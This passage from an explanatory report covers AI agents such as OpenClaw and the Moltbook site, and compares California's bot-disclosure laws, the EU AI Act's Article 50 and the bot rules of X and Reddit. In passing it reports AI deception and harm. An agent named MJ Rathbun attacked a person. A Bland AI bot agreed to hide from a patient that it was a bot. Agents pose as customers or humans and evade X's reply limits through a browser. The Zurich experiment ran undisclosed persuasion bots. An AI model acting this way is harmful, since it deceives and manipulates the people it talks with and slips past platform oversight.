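| Sam Altman | 3 February | "Moltbook maybe (is a passing fad) but OpenClaw is not" | The site and the software, separately |
| Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer | February | Not "particularly interesting" | The site |

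"Takeoff" and "singularity" both refer to AI rapidly surpassing human abilities. Musk's remark, which Fortune (2026) also quoted, is a claim about where AI is heading, and the faults in Moltbook's database are not evidence for or against it.

Of the six, only Karpathy clearly changed his assessment, and only in part. Platformer reports that the screenshots behind his first remark were fake. In his follow-up, he advised people not to run the software, saying he had tried it only in an isolated computing environment, "and even then I was scared".

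He still defended the idea of large agent networks. He wrote that so many capable agents sharing one lasting space was "simply unprecedented", and that most of the disagreement was between people who judge AI by its present state and those who judge it by how fast it is improving. His figure of 150,000 agents overstates the scale because it appears to count registrations, which far exceeded active agents, but his argument about the pace of improvement doesn't depend on that figure.

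Willison's praise and his warning appeared in the same post, so he hadn't changed his mind between them. He enjoyed reading the site and found useful technical tips there, but had "not been brave enough" to install OpenClaw. He later dismissed most of the content as slop, but still took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful in recent months.

Before Wiz published its findings, Marcus warned that owners were giving an insecure program full access to their passwords and data. In Roytburg's article, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel makes the related point that these agents operate "as 'you'" and so bypass the protections that normally keep one application away from another's data.

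Altman and Bosworth both worked for companies that soon had a stake in the matter. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator 11 days after Altman's remark, which fits his view that the software would outlast Moltbook. Bosworth was amused by people sneaking onto the site to pose as bots but unimpressed by the site itself. Meta later bought Moltbook, but that doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, since the company's stated interest was in the directory.

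## What disclosure laws and platform rules require of automated accounts

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, identified itself as an AI. California's bot law, the B.O.T. Act (SB 1001), would not have required this, because the agent was not selling anything or trying to sway an election. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law in September 2018, and it took effect in July 2019, years before language models could run accounts unaided. The European Union has since adopted a much broader rule, and some California lawmakers have tried to do the same.

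### California's B.O.T. Act

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account when almost none of its actions or posts are "the result of a person". *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability under this section, even if the message is false, but California's general laws against fraud and false advertising still apply.

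The Act's prohibition applies to bots on any public-facing website or app, including small forums. Some summaries wrongly limit it to sites with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", but the prohibition uses the broader term "online".

The table applies the Act to four kinds of account. The answers follow from the statute's wording, and a court could read it differently.

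| Account | Is it a bot? | Does the Act prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent posting to other agents on Moltbook | Yes, if it posts autonomously | Probably not, because the site presents every account as an agent |
| A human posing as an agent | No | No |
| An agent whose owner dictates its posts | Probably not | Probably not |
| An unlabelled agent selling to people on X | Yes, if it posts autonomously | Only if its owner means to deceive buyers about the content as well as the account |

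The X case is closest to what the legislature had in mind, but even there the Act has gaps. An agent that poses as a customer to recommend a headset deceives buyers about the content of its message if it invents six months of happy use. If it only passes on an accurate price, however, hiding that it is a bot probably doesn't break the Act. Another difficulty is that an owner who told an agent to increase sales, without knowing that it would pose as a customer, could plausibly deny intending to mislead anyone.

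"The result of a person" is also vague. A dictated post clearly results from a person, but it is less clear whether the replies do in the case of the Moltbook owner who ordered "stealth evangelism" and left the agent to write every one. Outsiders usually can't tell these arrangements apart, so the definition is hard to apply even where its meaning is clear.

### The dispute over widening the law

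The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), by Assembly Member Lori Wilson, would have dropped the need to prove deceptive intent. As amended, the bill covered any automated account that a reasonable person could believe is human. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it identified itself at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about being a bot. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

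Supporters of the bill argued that people can no longer spot bots themselves. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's hearing, cites an experiment in which most of the 1,000 participants could not tell human posts from a bot's. It also quotes the California State Association of Psychiatrists, which worried about undisclosed bots in online psychiatric support, where people can be harmed without buying anything or voting.

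The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that a rule covering all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It argued that some chatbots merely pass a person's speech through a program, as when a help page gives pre-written answers. It added that people also write the code of more sophisticated chatbots.

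The committee largely accepted this for scripted bots but doubted that it extends to generative AI, because programmers don't determine what a language model will write. It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett suggested that as a system makes more of the choices, its output becomes less closely tied to any human's protected speech. The committee also noted that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than other limits on speech, and that AB 410 would have let a bot discuss anything once it had identified itself.

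These replies are strongest for agents that post without their owners' direction. The committee conceded that when someone closely shapes a model's output to express their own views, the law might restrict that person's speech. Some Moltbook owners do roughly this. A court weighing a free-speech defence would need to know how much of a post came from the owner, and it could not tell this from the post or its timing.

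Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, opposed the bill for a different reason. The draft defined bots as accounts whose posts do not come from a human "or are the result of generative artificial intelligence". Oakland Privacy feared that listing AI separately would imply that an AI bot might count as a person, and asked for the phrase to be removed. The bill's author instead moved the duties from the bot to the person using it, which made clear who would be liable, but the final text still mentioned AI output separately.

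AB 410 also posed a practical problem because it would have made owners responsible for bot behaviour that they could not fully control. It is easy to program a bot to introduce itself as a bot, but much harder to guarantee that it will never deny being one. The committee described a Bland AI customer-service bot that had instructions to disclose that it was a bot but readily agreed to hide this from a patient.

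California's Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2 on 3 June 2025. The Senate's Appropriations Committee then held it on 29 August, and LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) lists no later action. According to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), the legislature finished sending bills to the governor on 31 August 2026. The bill therefore appears to have lapsed at the end of the two-year session.

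California did enact a narrower rule, AB 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer would otherwise be misled. The penalty is up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law could cover a large retailer's support agent but not a hobbyist's agent.

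Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159. California lets any "person" request public records or comment at government meetings, and legislators feared that agents would flood officials with automated submissions. *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from the meaning of "person" in the laws that grant these rights. People may still use an agent to take part if the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to fake a human's involvement.

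SB 1159 partly addresses Oakland Privacy's worry because it includes a provision that it should not be read to imply that AI counts as a person under other laws. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists the final votes as 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate.

### The European Union's broader duty

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive them, sell them something or influence their vote. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it into service under their own name.

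The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, set four conditions:

- The system must be an AI system, which excludes simple automatic replies.
- Its provider must intend it for a two-way exchange.
- The exchange must be direct, without a human passing on the output.
- The other party must be a human being.

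The guidelines name AI bots on social networks as an example. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to identify itself wherever interaction is reasonably likely.

Under the guidelines, providers should also make agents disclose whom they are acting for, which is information Shambaugh lacked. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50(1) itself requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI. The EU's Court of Justice would have to decide whether providers must make agents name the people behind them.

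Moltbook is a harder case than X. The guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls" whose output is not intended to reach people. Moltbook's posts are addressed to agents, but the site invites humans to read them, so this exclusion doesn't clearly apply. The duty itself doesn't clearly apply either, since someone who can only read is not in a two-way exchange. The guidelines count AI content that elicits a human response as possible interaction, but they don't discuss an audience that can't respond on the site.

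Even if the duty applies, a provider could argue that disclosure is unnecessary because everyone knows Moltbook is for agents. The Commission allows this exception only where there is "almost no doubt left", and is especially strict if the audience may include children or other vulnerable people.

Article 50(4) of the Act may suit a read-only forum better, because it doesn't depend on interaction. It requires anyone using AI professionally to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has properly reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A financial firm whose agent posts market analysis on Moltbook might therefore need a label, but a hobbyist whose agent does the same would not, because this duty doesn't cover purely personal use.

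It is also unclear who the provider of an OpenClaw agent is. Releasing an AI system as free, open-source software doesn't exempt it from Article 50, but the guidelines do exempt open-source components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw needs a separate language model to work, so its foundation might call it a component. But it turns a model into an agent, and people install it for that purpose. An owner who modifies an agent and runs it under their own name might also be a provider, although the guidelines' examples are companies and public bodies.

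Article 50(1) of the AI Act binds providers, not people who only use a system. An owner who is only a user could therefore tell an agent to hide that it is an AI without breaching that provision themselves. Platforms that only host the posts are not responsible under the Act either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve labels.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone who suspects a breach may complain to them.

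### What the platforms require

X has stricter written rules than California. X's *Developer Agreement* requires automated accounts that post through its API, the official interface for programs, to display an "Automated" label. Each profile must also say that the account is a bot and who operates it. X's *Automation rules* forbid unsolicited messages and any automation that bypasses the API, such as a script that operates the website. An agent that posts through a web browser therefore breaks the rules even if its profile makes the required disclosures.

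In February 2026, X added a technical limit on automated replies. PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) reports that programs can now reply through the API only to people who have mentioned or quoted them. X can enforce this limit without judging whether an account is deceptive. But it doesn't affect replies typed on the site, so an agent that controls a browser and passes for a human user could avoid it.

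Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the platform's rules for automated accounts on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports. Permitted automated accounts carry an [App] label, which has appeared on profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The label doesn't identify the operator, whereas X's rule requires the profile to do so.

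Reddit may ask for proof that a human controls an account without the label if the account behaves suspiciously, for example by posting unusually fast. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) describes checks using passkeys, which are logins stored on a person's device, or biometric services. These checks can show that a human is present at that moment, but the human could then hand the account back to an agent. An agent that posts only a few times a day may never trigger a check.

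Platforms remove many bot accounts, but their enforcement figures give little indication of how many they miss. Shopifreaks reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day. The California committee's analysis cites Meta's estimate that about 3% of its accounts were fake in the last quarter of 2024, when the company acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts. It also describes a 2024 test in which researchers created AI-run accounts on major platforms, and the platforms neither detected nor removed them. That test predates the 2026 measures on X and Reddit, which may work better.

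Moltbook does not need to label individual accounts, so its rules focus on responsibility. Its terms of service changed days after Meta bought the site. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that the new terms give agents no legal rights and make users fully responsible for what their agents do. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* adds that users are also responsible for what their agents fail to do. Making users responsible is useful only if someone can find an agent's owner. Meta executive Vishal Shah, whom TechRound quotes, described Moltbook as a registry where agents are "tethered to human owners", but in practice the link is an email address and an X account, which may be anonymous.

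### The Zurich experiment and the limits of a label

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment tested how well the accounts could influence people on controversial topics. When it became public in 2025, many users were upset to learn that they had been debating bots. Global Dating Insights links the backlash to Reddit's new labelling rules.

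This is good evidence against EFF's claim that a general disclosure rule serves no significant interest. Nobody was selling anything or seeking votes, so the B.O.T. Act would not have applied. Yet the users had given their time, and sometimes their trust, to accounts they thought were other people. A label would have let them decide whether to take part.

The researchers wanted to see how the accounts did when people took them for humans, so a label would have changed the experiment. The EU's rule might not have required one anyway. The AI Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, and the Commission's guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Research ethics and data protection rules would still apply. The operators who most want to deceive people have the most reason to ignore a labelling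 rule, so unless platforms can detect them, the rule mainly affects operators who are willing to comply.

Labeling an account as automated doesn't resolve every complaint about an honest operator. In early 2025, critics accused Meta of "digital blackface" over Liv, an AI profile that presented itself as a Black queer mother of two, because mostly white programmers had created it. Disclosing that Liv was an AI would not have addressed their objection. A label also doesn't necessarily identify anyone to blame when an agent causes harm. To address this, X's profile rule and the Commission's guidelines also require the operator's name, but an operator can give a pseudonym, and neither requires anyone to check it.
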